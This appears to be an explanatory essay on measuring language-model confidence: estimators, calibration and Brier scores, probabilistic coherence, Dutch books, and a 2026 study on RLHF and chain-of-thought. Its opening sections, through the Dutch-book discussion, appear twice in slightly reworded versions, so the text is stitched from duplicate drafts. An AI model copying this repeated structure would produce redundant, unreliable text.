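# Do RLHF and Chain-of-Thought Make Language-Model Confidence Coherent, or Only More Useful?

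## What makes a model's confidence useful, and what makes it coherent

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. When it answers a question, it can also give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. A company can use these numbers to let software act on high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person or a more expensive model. This requires the numbers to track how often the answers are correct. Most research on language-model confidence measures this, for example by checking what fraction of the answers given with 80% confidence were correct.

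A model's confidence can also be tested for coherence, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow and gets 70%, then opens a new conversation, asks whether tomorrow will stay dry, and gets 50%. Either number might be a sensible forecast alone, but they add up to 120%, and the probabilities must add up to 100% because exactly one of the two things will happen.

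A model's confidence is useful if it tracks the truth, and coherent if its confidence values on related questions all fit one probability distribution. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that two standard ways of improving language models, RLHF (training on human preferences) and chain-of-thought (having the model write out its reasoning first), make confidence more useful without restoring coherence. To judge this claim, we need to be fairly precise about what "useful" and "coherent" mean and where the confidence values come from.

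### Three ways of getting a number

A language model has no single internal quantity that is its confidence in an answer, so researchers need a procedure, usually called a confidence estimator, that turns the model's behaviour into a number between 0 and 1.

Verbal confidence is the simplest measure. After the model answers, a researcher sends a follow-up message asking for the probability that the answer is correct and telling the model to write only the number. This works on any chat model, including those that companies offer only through an interface. But the number is generated text, so it can be accurate only to the extent that the model has some access to its own reliability and expresses it correctly as a number.

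Logit-based confidence goes below the surface of the text. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The experimenter shows the model a question $x$ with a proposed answer $y$, asks whether the answer is correct, and looks at the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token:

$$\hat c(x,y)=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

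The division discards whatever probability went to other replies, and the result is not obviously a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a next-token probability concerns which word will appear in a text, not whether a proposition is true. They still defend nearly the same ratio, with "yes", "no" and their synonyms, as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, on the grounds that a model is more likely to assent to what it believes more strongly. They make an exception for models that have learned to lie.

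Agreement-based confidence is the share of a model's repeated answers that agree with the answer at issue, so it does not use the model's reports about itself. The experimenter asks the model the same question, say, sixteen times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning, usually with a language model as the judge. If eleven of sixteen replies give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the confidence in 1932 is 11/16, or about 0.69. Matta and colleagues use a version called SliCK. The randomness in sampling reflects the model's uncertainty about the world only if how often the model gives each answer exactly matches how strongly it believes that answer. This is a strong assumption, which Matta and colleagues state explicitly and most users of the method do not. The experimenter sets the amount of randomness (the "temperature"), and with the randomness turned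 off, every reply is the same and the confidence is always 1, although the model's knowledge has not changed.

How coherent a model appears depends heavily on the estimator. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights, 480 pairs of questions, with one question asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. When they used the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", a method similar to True/False, the sum of the two answers' probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. A finding of incoherence therefore always applies to a model and an estimator together. Either the model's beliefs (if it has any) are inconsistent, or the estimator distorts them.

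### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. For a language model, calibration means that among answers with confidence $p$ a fraction $p$ are correct. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, and so on) and compare, within each bin $b$, the average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ with the fraction correct $\text{acc}_b$. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps and weights each bin by its share of the answers, $n_b$ out of $N$:

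$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Root-mean-square calibration error, or RMSCE, squares the gaps before averaging, so that a few large gaps weigh more than many small ones:

$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It assigns confidence 0.9 to 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It assigns confidence 0.5 to the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. Confidence is 0.15 too high in the first bin and matches accuracy in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 and RMSCE is √(0.6 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.116.

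Discrimination, the other half of usefulness, is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The hundred answers above score about 0.63, which is poor, mainly because so many of the comparisons are ties. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC, so a good score is no evidence that answers given 0.9 confidence are right about nine times in ten.

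The Brier score takes in both halves. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c$ and the outcome $z$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j-z_j)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by reporting honestly. To see why, suppose the forecaster's true probability is $q$ and the report is $c$. The expected penalty is

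$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

and the only part the forecaster controls, $(c-q)^2$, vanishes at $c=q$. ECE has no such property.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, describe the Brier score as a joint measure, and the algebra makes plain what it joins. If all answers in a bin share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two terms:

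$$\text{Brier}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2+\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)$$

The left term is RMSCE squared. The right term is small when the model discriminates well, so that each bin holds nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. For the hundred answers, the terms are 0.0135 and 0.2125, so almost all of the penalty comes from the model's failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers would miss this if a paper reported only the calibration error.

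### Coherence

A model's confidence is coherent if the probabilities it gives to different questions fit together under the ordinary rules of probability, which none of these measures checks. Here $P(A)$ is the probability that a model gives to $A$, and $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability it gives to $B$ supposing that $A$ holds.

- Complements: $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$. Rain at 0.7 leaves 0.3 for a dry day.
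- Additivity: if $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)$. Light rain at 0.4 and heavy rain at 0.3 make rain 0.7. It follows that the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question sum to 1.
- The product rule: $P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$. If rain has 0.7, and wind has 0.5 supposing it rains, then rain with wind has 0.35.
- Monotonicity under entailment: if $A$ cannot be true without $B$, then $P(A)\le P(B)$. Heavy rain is never more probable than rain.
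- The law of total probability: $P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid\text{not }B)$. Let a cold front have an even chance of arriving, and let rain have 0.9 with the front and 0.5 without it. Then rain has to get 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7.

A set of stated probabilities can pass several of these checks and fail another, so it helps to have a single condition that covers them all. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives this condition in geometric form. Each possible world is written as a row, with a 1 for every statement that is true in that world and a 0 for every statement that is false. For the statements "rain" and "dry" there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these rows. In this example, the weighted averages are the pairs $(q, 1-q)$ with $q$ between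 0 and 1, which form a line segment. The pair (0.7, 0.5) is not on that segment, so it is incoherent.

Matta and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities should be consistent even across separate conversations, because they describe the same world. A person who gives one probability for rain on Monday and, in another conversation, a higher one for rain with cold that day has made a mistake. This is their reply to the fair objection that the model has not contradicted itself within either conversation, and it seems right for factual questions to the same model. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sensibly adds that a test should keep the model's role fixed, because it is unclear that the probabilities should be consistent if the model is a weather forecaster in one prompt and somebody else in the other.

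A related requirement is faithfulness, which here means that confidence stays the same when someone rewords a question or an answer without changing its meaning. If a model gives different numbers for "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Is rain coming tomorrow?", those numbers describe its confidence in the sentences rather than in the event both ask about. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats faithfulness as a precondition for coherence, since the rules above relate confidence in different events.

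Current systems break even the simplest rule. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs when tested with the next-token method. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev came much closer to following the rule, missing by 0.064 on average, but that is still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

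### Dutch books

The classic argument for these rules treats probabilities as prices. Suppose a forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 regards $0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. If the forecaster also gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5, a bookmaker can sell the forecaster one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the forecaster loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If both probabilities had been 0.4, the bookmaker could have bought the two tickets for $0.80 and collected $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book.

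In general, let the bookmaker place a stake $b_i$ on each event $E_i$ at the forecaster's price $p(E_i)$, with a negative stake for selling. In world $\omega$ the bookmaker's profit is

$$\sum_i b_i\bigl(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if $E_i$ happens in that world and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes the sum positive in every world.

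The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing in "Truth and Probability" that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability is open to such a book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea, above all in *La prévision* (1937), and introduced the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that avoid such a book. The theorem is that no Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities if and only if they fit some probability distribution. The "only if" half is the valuable one for testing models, because it guarantees that a search over all possible stakes will find any violation, whereas checking only complements can miss violations elsewhere. Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so Andrews caps the total stake and uses a linear program to find the largest guaranteed loss, which is 0.10 per dollar of stakes for the rain prices.

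The Dutch book argument is a weaker case for calling incoherence irrational than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reviews several objections. An incoherent forecaster loses nothing if no clever bookmaker turns up, or if the forecaster declines to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that reversing every bet gives the same forecaster a sure gain, which he called a "Czech book". A language model does not ordinarily bet. I think most readers would still grant that exposure to a sure loss is a sign of inconsistent probabilities.

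## What makes a model's confidence useful, and what makes it coherent

A language model can answer a question and also estimate, as a number, how likely its answer is to be right. A company can let software act on the high-confidence answers and send the rest to a person or a more expensive model. For this to work, the model's confidence has to match how often its answers are correct. Most research on language-model confidence measures this match, for example by checking how many of the answers given with 80% confidence were correct.

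A different test can be run without knowing any correct answers. Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow and gets 70%, then opens a new conversation, asks whether tomorrow will stay dry, and gets 50%. Either forecast might be sensible on its own, but the two are inconsistent because exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%, not 120%.

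Confidence is useful if it tracks the truth, and coherent if the numbers a model gives on related questions fit one probability distribution. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) state in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that training on human preferences (RLHF) and having the model write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought) make confidence more useful without restoring coherence. Judging that claim requires fairly precise definitions of "useful" and "coherent", and of where the confidence numbers come from.

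### Three ways of getting a number

A language model has no single internal quantity that is its confidence in an answer, so researchers need a procedure, usually called a confidence estimator, that turns the model's behaviour into a number between 0 and 1.

Verbal confidence is the simplest kind. After the model answers, a researcher sends a follow-up message asking for the probability that the guess is correct and telling the model to write only the number. This works on any chat model, including those that companies offer only through an interface. But the number is also generated text, so it can be accurate only to the extent that the model has some access to its own reliability and expresses it correctly as a number.

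Logit-based confidence goes below the surface of the text. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The experimenter shows the model a question $x$ with a proposed answer $y$, asks whether the answer is correct, and looks at the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token:

$$\hat c(x,y)=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

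The division discards any probability that went to other replies, and the result is not obviously a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a next-token probability concerns which word will appear in a text, not whether a proposition is true. They still defend nearly the same ratio, using "yes", "no" and their synonyms, as a measure of how strongly a model believes something, since a model with a stronger belief is more likely to assent. They make an exception for models that have learned to lie.

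Agreement-based confidence is computed from the model's repeated answers to a question, rather than from its reports about itself. The experimenter asks the same question, for example, sixteen times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, sorts the answers by meaning (usually with a language model as the judge), and takes the share that agree with the answer at issue. If eleven of sixteen replies give 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the confidence in 1932 is 11/16, or about 0.69. Matta and colleagues use a version called SliCK. Randomness in sampling matches uncertainty about the world only if the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its degree of belief in that answer. Matta and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, while most users of the method leave it tacit. It is a strong assumption because the experimenter sets the amount of randomness (the "temperature").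 With the randomness turned off, every reply is the same and the confidence is always 1, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

How incoherent a model appears depends heavily on the estimator. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights, 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text, and the other asked whether it did not. When they estimated confidence from the next-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", a method closely related to True/False, the probabilities for the two questions, which should sum to 1, were off by 0.293 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities, they were off by 0.122. A finding of incoherence therefore always applies to a model and an estimator together. Either the model's beliefs (if it has any) are inconsistent, or the estimator distorts them.

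### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses. For a language model, calibration means that among answers with confidence $p$ a fraction $p$ are correct. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort them into bins (0 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, and so on) and compare, within each bin $b$, the average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ with the fraction correct $\text{acc}_b$. Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the absolute gaps and weights each bin by its share of the answers, $n_b$ out of $N$:

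$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Root-mean-square calibration error, or RMSCE, squares the gaps before averaging, so that a few large gaps weigh more than many small ones:

$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr)^2}$$

For example, a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.5. It gets 45 of the first group (75%) and 20 of the second (50%) right. The 0.9 bin is off by 0.15 and the 0.5 bin is exact, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and RMSCE is the square root of 0.6 × 0.0225, about 0.116.

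The other half of usefulness is discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The hundred answers above score about 0.63, which is poor. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUROC. A good score is therefore no evidence that answers given 0.9 confidence are right about 90% of the time.

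The Brier score takes in both halves. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c$ and the outcome $z$, where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j-z_j)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by reporting honestly. To see why, suppose the forecaster's true probability is $q$ and the report is $c$. The expected penalty is

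$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

and the only part the forecaster controls, $(c-q)^2$, vanishes at $c=q$.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, describe the Brier score as a joint measure, and the algebra makes plain what it joins. If all answers in a bin share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two terms:

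$$\text{Brier}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b)^2+\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)$$

The left term is RMSCE squared. The right term is small when the model discriminates well, because each bin then holds nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. For the hundred answers, the terms are 0.0135 and 0.2125. Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, which the calibration error does not measure.

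### Coherence

None of these measures compares a model's confidence on one question with its confidence on another. Coherence depends on that comparison, and its rules are the rules of probability. Here $P(A)$ is the probability that a model gives to $A$, and $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability it gives to $B$ supposing that $A$ holds.

- Complements: $P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$. Rain at 0.7 leaves 0.3 for a dry day.
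- Additivity: if $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, $P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)$. Light rain at 0.4 and heavy rain at 0.3 make rain 0.7. It follows that the probabilities of all the possible answers to a question sum to 1.
- The product rule: $P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$. If rain has 0.7, and wind has 0.5 supposing it rains, then rain with wind has 0.35.
- Monotonicity under entailment: if $A$ cannot be true without $B$, then $P(A)\le P(B)$. Heavy rain is never more probable than rain.
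- The law of total probability: $P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid\text{not }B)$. Let a cold front have an even chance of arriving, and let rain have 0.9 with the front and 0.5 without it. Then rain has to get 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.7.

A set of stated probabilities can pass several of these checks and fail another. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, expresses the whole requirement geometrically. Each possible world is a row of numbers, with 1 for every statement that is true in that world and 0 for every statement that is false. For "rain" and "dry" there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the rows. In this example, the weighted averages are the pairs $(q, 1-q)$, which form a straight line, and (0.7, 0.5) is incoherent because it lies off that line.

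Matta and colleagues argue that a model's answers in separate conversations should be coherent with each other, even if neither conversation contains a contradiction, because the answers estimate quantities in the same world. Someone who thinks rain and cold together are more likely than rain alone has made a mistake, even if the two opinions came up on different occasions. This seems right for factual questions put to the same model. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sensibly adds that a test should keep the model's role fixed, because it is unclear whether the numbers should match when the prompts give it different roles.

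Confidence must also be faithful, which here means that it stays the same when someone rewords a question or an answer without changing its meaning. If a model gives different probabilities for "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Is rain coming tomorrow?", its confidence depends on the wording as well as the event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats faithfulness as a precondition for coherence, since the rules above relate events.

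Current systems break even the simplest rule. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs under the next-token method. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev came much closer to following the rule, but its average miss of 0.064 is still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce.

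### Dutch books

The classic argument for these rules treats probabilities as prices. Suppose a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. If the forecaster also gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5, a bookmaker can sell the forecaster one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both prices had been 40 cents, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from the forecaster for 80 cents and collected $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses somebody money in every possible outcome.

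In general, let the bookmaker place a stake $b_i$ on each event $E_i$ at the forecaster's price $p(E_i)$, with a negative stake for selling. In world $\omega$ the bookmaker's profit is

$$\sum_i b_i\bigl(\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if $E_i$ happens in that world and 0 otherwise. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes the sum positive in every world.

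The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing, in his essay "Truth and Probability", that anyone whose beliefs break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, used the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that avoid one. Under a theorem that goes back to de Finetti, no Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities if and only if they fit some probability distribution. This makes the theorem attractive for testing models, because a search over all possible stakes finds any violation, while checking only complements can miss some. Doubling the stakes doubles the loss, so Andrews caps the total stake and uses a linear program to find the largest guaranteed loss, which for the rain prices is 10 cents per dollar staked.

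This argument that incoherence is irrational is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reviews the objections. The forecaster loses no money if no bookmaker turns up, or by declining to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that reversing every bet gives the incoherent forecaster a sure gain, a "Czech book". A language model does not ordinarily bet. Despite these objections, the forecaster is still inconsistent, valuing the two rain tickets at 1.20 dollars when the pair is worth exactly one dollar no matter what happens.

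A harder objection is that full coherence would require a probability of 1 for every theorem of logic and mathematics, including those nobody has proved yet, because theorems are true in all possible worlds. A person who gives an open conjecture a probability of 0.5 looks reasonable but is vulnerable to a Dutch book if the conjecture is a theorem. It therefore makes sense to test coherence on small sets of questions whose relations are plain from the wording, such as a statement and its negation.

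### How the properties come apart

Matta and colleagues give the standard example of calibration without discrimination. Suppose a model answers 40% of a test's questions correctly and its confidence is always 0.4. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy, so ECE and RMSCE are both exactly zero. AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie. The confidences are also incoherent, because three rival answers to the same question would each get 0.4, for a total of 1.2. The perfect calibration also depends on the test. If the same model gets 90% right on an easier test, a constant 0.4 is off by 0.5.

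Confidence can be coherent without being useful. Imagine a dogmatist who is certain of one complete and false story about the world, and who assigns 1 to every statement that is true in the story and 0 to every other statement. Complements sum to 1, products multiply correctly, and no bookmaker can guarantee a profit, because the dogmatist would break even if the story were true. But if the story is wrong on every question anyone asks, the dogmatist answers with confidence 1 and accuracy 0. Kato concludes more generally that passing a coherence check leaves calibration untested. In language models, saturation is milder than dogmatism but can have a similar effect. When nearly all confidence reports lie close to 0 or 1, some coherence checks are easy to pass, since 1 × 1 = 1.

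Confidence can be calibrated without being coherent, though this is less obvious. For example, a forecaster might give separate probabilities for "rain" and "dry" over ten days, five of them wet.

| Day | Weather | "Rain" | "Dry" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | rain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | rain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | dry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | dry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
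| 6 | rain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 7 | rain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 8 | dry | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 | dry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | dry | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A forecaster gives separate probabilities for "rain" and "dry" on each of ten days. "Rain" gets 0.6 on days 1 to 5, when it rains on three days, and 0.4 on the other five, when it rains on two. "Dry" gets 0.6 on days 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, of which three are dry, and 0.4 on the other five, of which two are dry. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and both discriminate a little, with an AUROC of 0.6. But the two probabilities sum to 1 only on days 3 and 8. On the other eight days they sum to 1.2 or 0.8, so a bookmaker who knew nothing about the weather could make a certain profit of 20 cents a day by trading bets that pay $1 with the forecaster at those prices.

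Calibration is a property of averages over many questions, while coherence depends on how the answers to related questions fit together. The last column of the table averages exactly 1 because, as Kato proves, if the answers to each question are calibrated, their averages must be coherent. Incoherence that leans consistently in one direction therefore refutes calibration. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels of which exactly one applied, the probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. We can conclude without knowing the right labels that at least one of the three sets of answers is miscalibrated, but we can't tell which from the sums alone.

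Making forecasts coherent and more accurate can worsen their calibration error, as the table shows. On day 1, the pair (0.6, 0.6) has a total squared error of 0.52 whether it rains or not, while the coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) has 0.50 either way. If the forecaster makes this change on all eight days with incoherent forecasts, the Brier score improves, and it would have improved in any weather. But the rain forecast is then 0.6 only on day 3, when it rained, and 0.4 only on day 8, when it did not, so ECE rises from zero to 0.08.

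### RLHF, chain-of-thought and RLVR

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes afterwards. As Hofweber and colleagues describe it, people rate the model's outputs, the ratings serve to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new outputs, and training then adjusts the language model's weights (its numerical parameters) to earn higher scores. A common version maximises

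$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the other term, with weight $\beta$, keeps the model in training, $\pi$, close to the model it started from, $\pi_0$. Raters can reward truthfulness along with helpfulness or brevity, although, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, it could be argued that they reward only what they believe to be true. Each response gets its own score, and nothing in the formula compares the answer to a question with the answer to its negation.

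Chain-of-thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In the simplest form, which Matta and colleagues use, the experimenter adds "Let's think step by step" to the question without changing the model. The text helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that has written the first half of a calculation can build on it instead of producing the result in one go. For the same reason, it matters when the model reports its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before the reasoning from confidence stated after it, because the two can draw on different information.

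Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human raters with a program that checks answers, so it uses problems such as calculations or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, the program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. RLVR is the usual way to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without being prompted to. In its basic form, it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence unless the designers add a term for it.

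## The 2026 study behind the claim: its tests and what they detect

Matta and colleagues presented their study in July 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. Their main model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, is a reasoning model, so any incoherence in the main results occurred despite chain-of-thought reasoning. The comparisons for RLHF and step-by-step prompting use other models and much smaller samples.

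The paper has seven measures, collectively called C1. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a companion abstract by Matta, Naphade and Zou, calls the same measures CoherenceBench and adds a training method, RLE, that directly penalises incoherent confidence.

### From sixteen answers to a number

For each question, the researchers drew 16 answers at temperature 0.5. The Qwen model, as judge, then read the answers one after another and gave each a short label, such as a name or a year. An answer's agreement-based confidence is the share of the 16 answers with the same label. The researchers also collected a verbal and a logit-based confidence for each answer.

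The name SliCK is a little misleading here because it originally referred to a different measure. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* to sort facts by how well a model knows them. They too sampled 16 answers at temperature 0.5 (for each of ten prompts), but they counted the share that matched the correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0 on their measure and 1 on the 2026 version. Only the 2026 version works as a confidence estimator, because it needs no answer key.

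The researchers also dropped every reply in which the model declined to answer or ran out of space. Suppose a model replies fourteen times that it doesn't know when a bridge opened and guesses 1932 twice. Its agreement-based confidence in 1932 is 2/2, or 1, although it gave that answer in only 2 of its 16 replies.

Dropping refusals probably also makes verbal confidence look worse, because it removes most of the low confidence values. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models from several families state high confidence in wrong answers, but almost always state near-zero confidence when they say they do not know.

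### The seven measures

| Group | Measure | Data | Ideal | Agreement-based result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Normalisation: how far the confidences in all the answers to a question sum from 1 | SimpleQA | 0 | 0, by construction |
| Structural | Conjunction: how far a two-step question departs from the product rule | MuSiQue | 0 | 0.257 |
| Structural | Entailment: how often the two-step question gets more confidence than its second step alone | MuSiQue | 0% | 31.0% |
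| Faithfulness | Reworded prompts: change in confidence | ParaRel | 0 | 0.163 |
| Faithfulness | Reworded answers: spread in confidence | SimpleQA | 0 | 0, by construction |
| Usefulness | RMSCE, with 20 bins | SimpleQA | 0 | 0.251 |
| Usefulness | AUROC | SimpleQA | 1 | 0.825 |

The study uses 1,500 short factual questions from SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, had already compared accuracy with both stated confidence and how often a model repeats an answer, so two of the study's three estimators had been used on this dataset before. The questions from MuSiQue take two steps to answer. ParaRel phrases each fact in several ways, and the study uses two phrasings per fact.

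The agreement-based estimator scores far better on usefulness than the other two. Its RMSCE is 0.251, against 0.778 for verbal and 0.700 for logit-based confidence. Its AUROC is 0.825, against 0.559 and 0.596, which are not far above chance. An RMSCE of 0.251 is still poor, since it means confidence typically differs from accuracy by 25 percentage points. The other two estimators give confidence near 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. An estimator that always gave 1 would have an RMSCE equal to the model's error rate, so it would score 0.778 on a model that is wrong about 78% of the time.

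Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ran similar estimators on other models in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, and this ranking did not always hold. With GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.644 for a logit-based estimator. With the small model Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, the logit-based estimator did better, at 0.817 against 0.785 for agreement. The advantage of agreement still seems real on hard questions.

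### Six answers, all nearly certain

The normalisation check averages the confidence for each distinct answer among the sixteen, then adds up the averages, which should come to 1. The average distance from 1 was 5.055 for verbal confidence and 4.132 for logit-based confidence. A typical total for verbal confidence was therefore about 6, as happens when a model gives six different answers to a question and is nearly certain of each.

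Confidences that sum to more than 1 over rival answers are also less useful, and detecting this requires no answer key. If six rival answers each have confidence 1, at most one of them is right, so the confidences are too high by at least 5 in total. In general, if the confidences sum to $S$, counting each distinct answer once, the total overconfidence is at least $S-1$.

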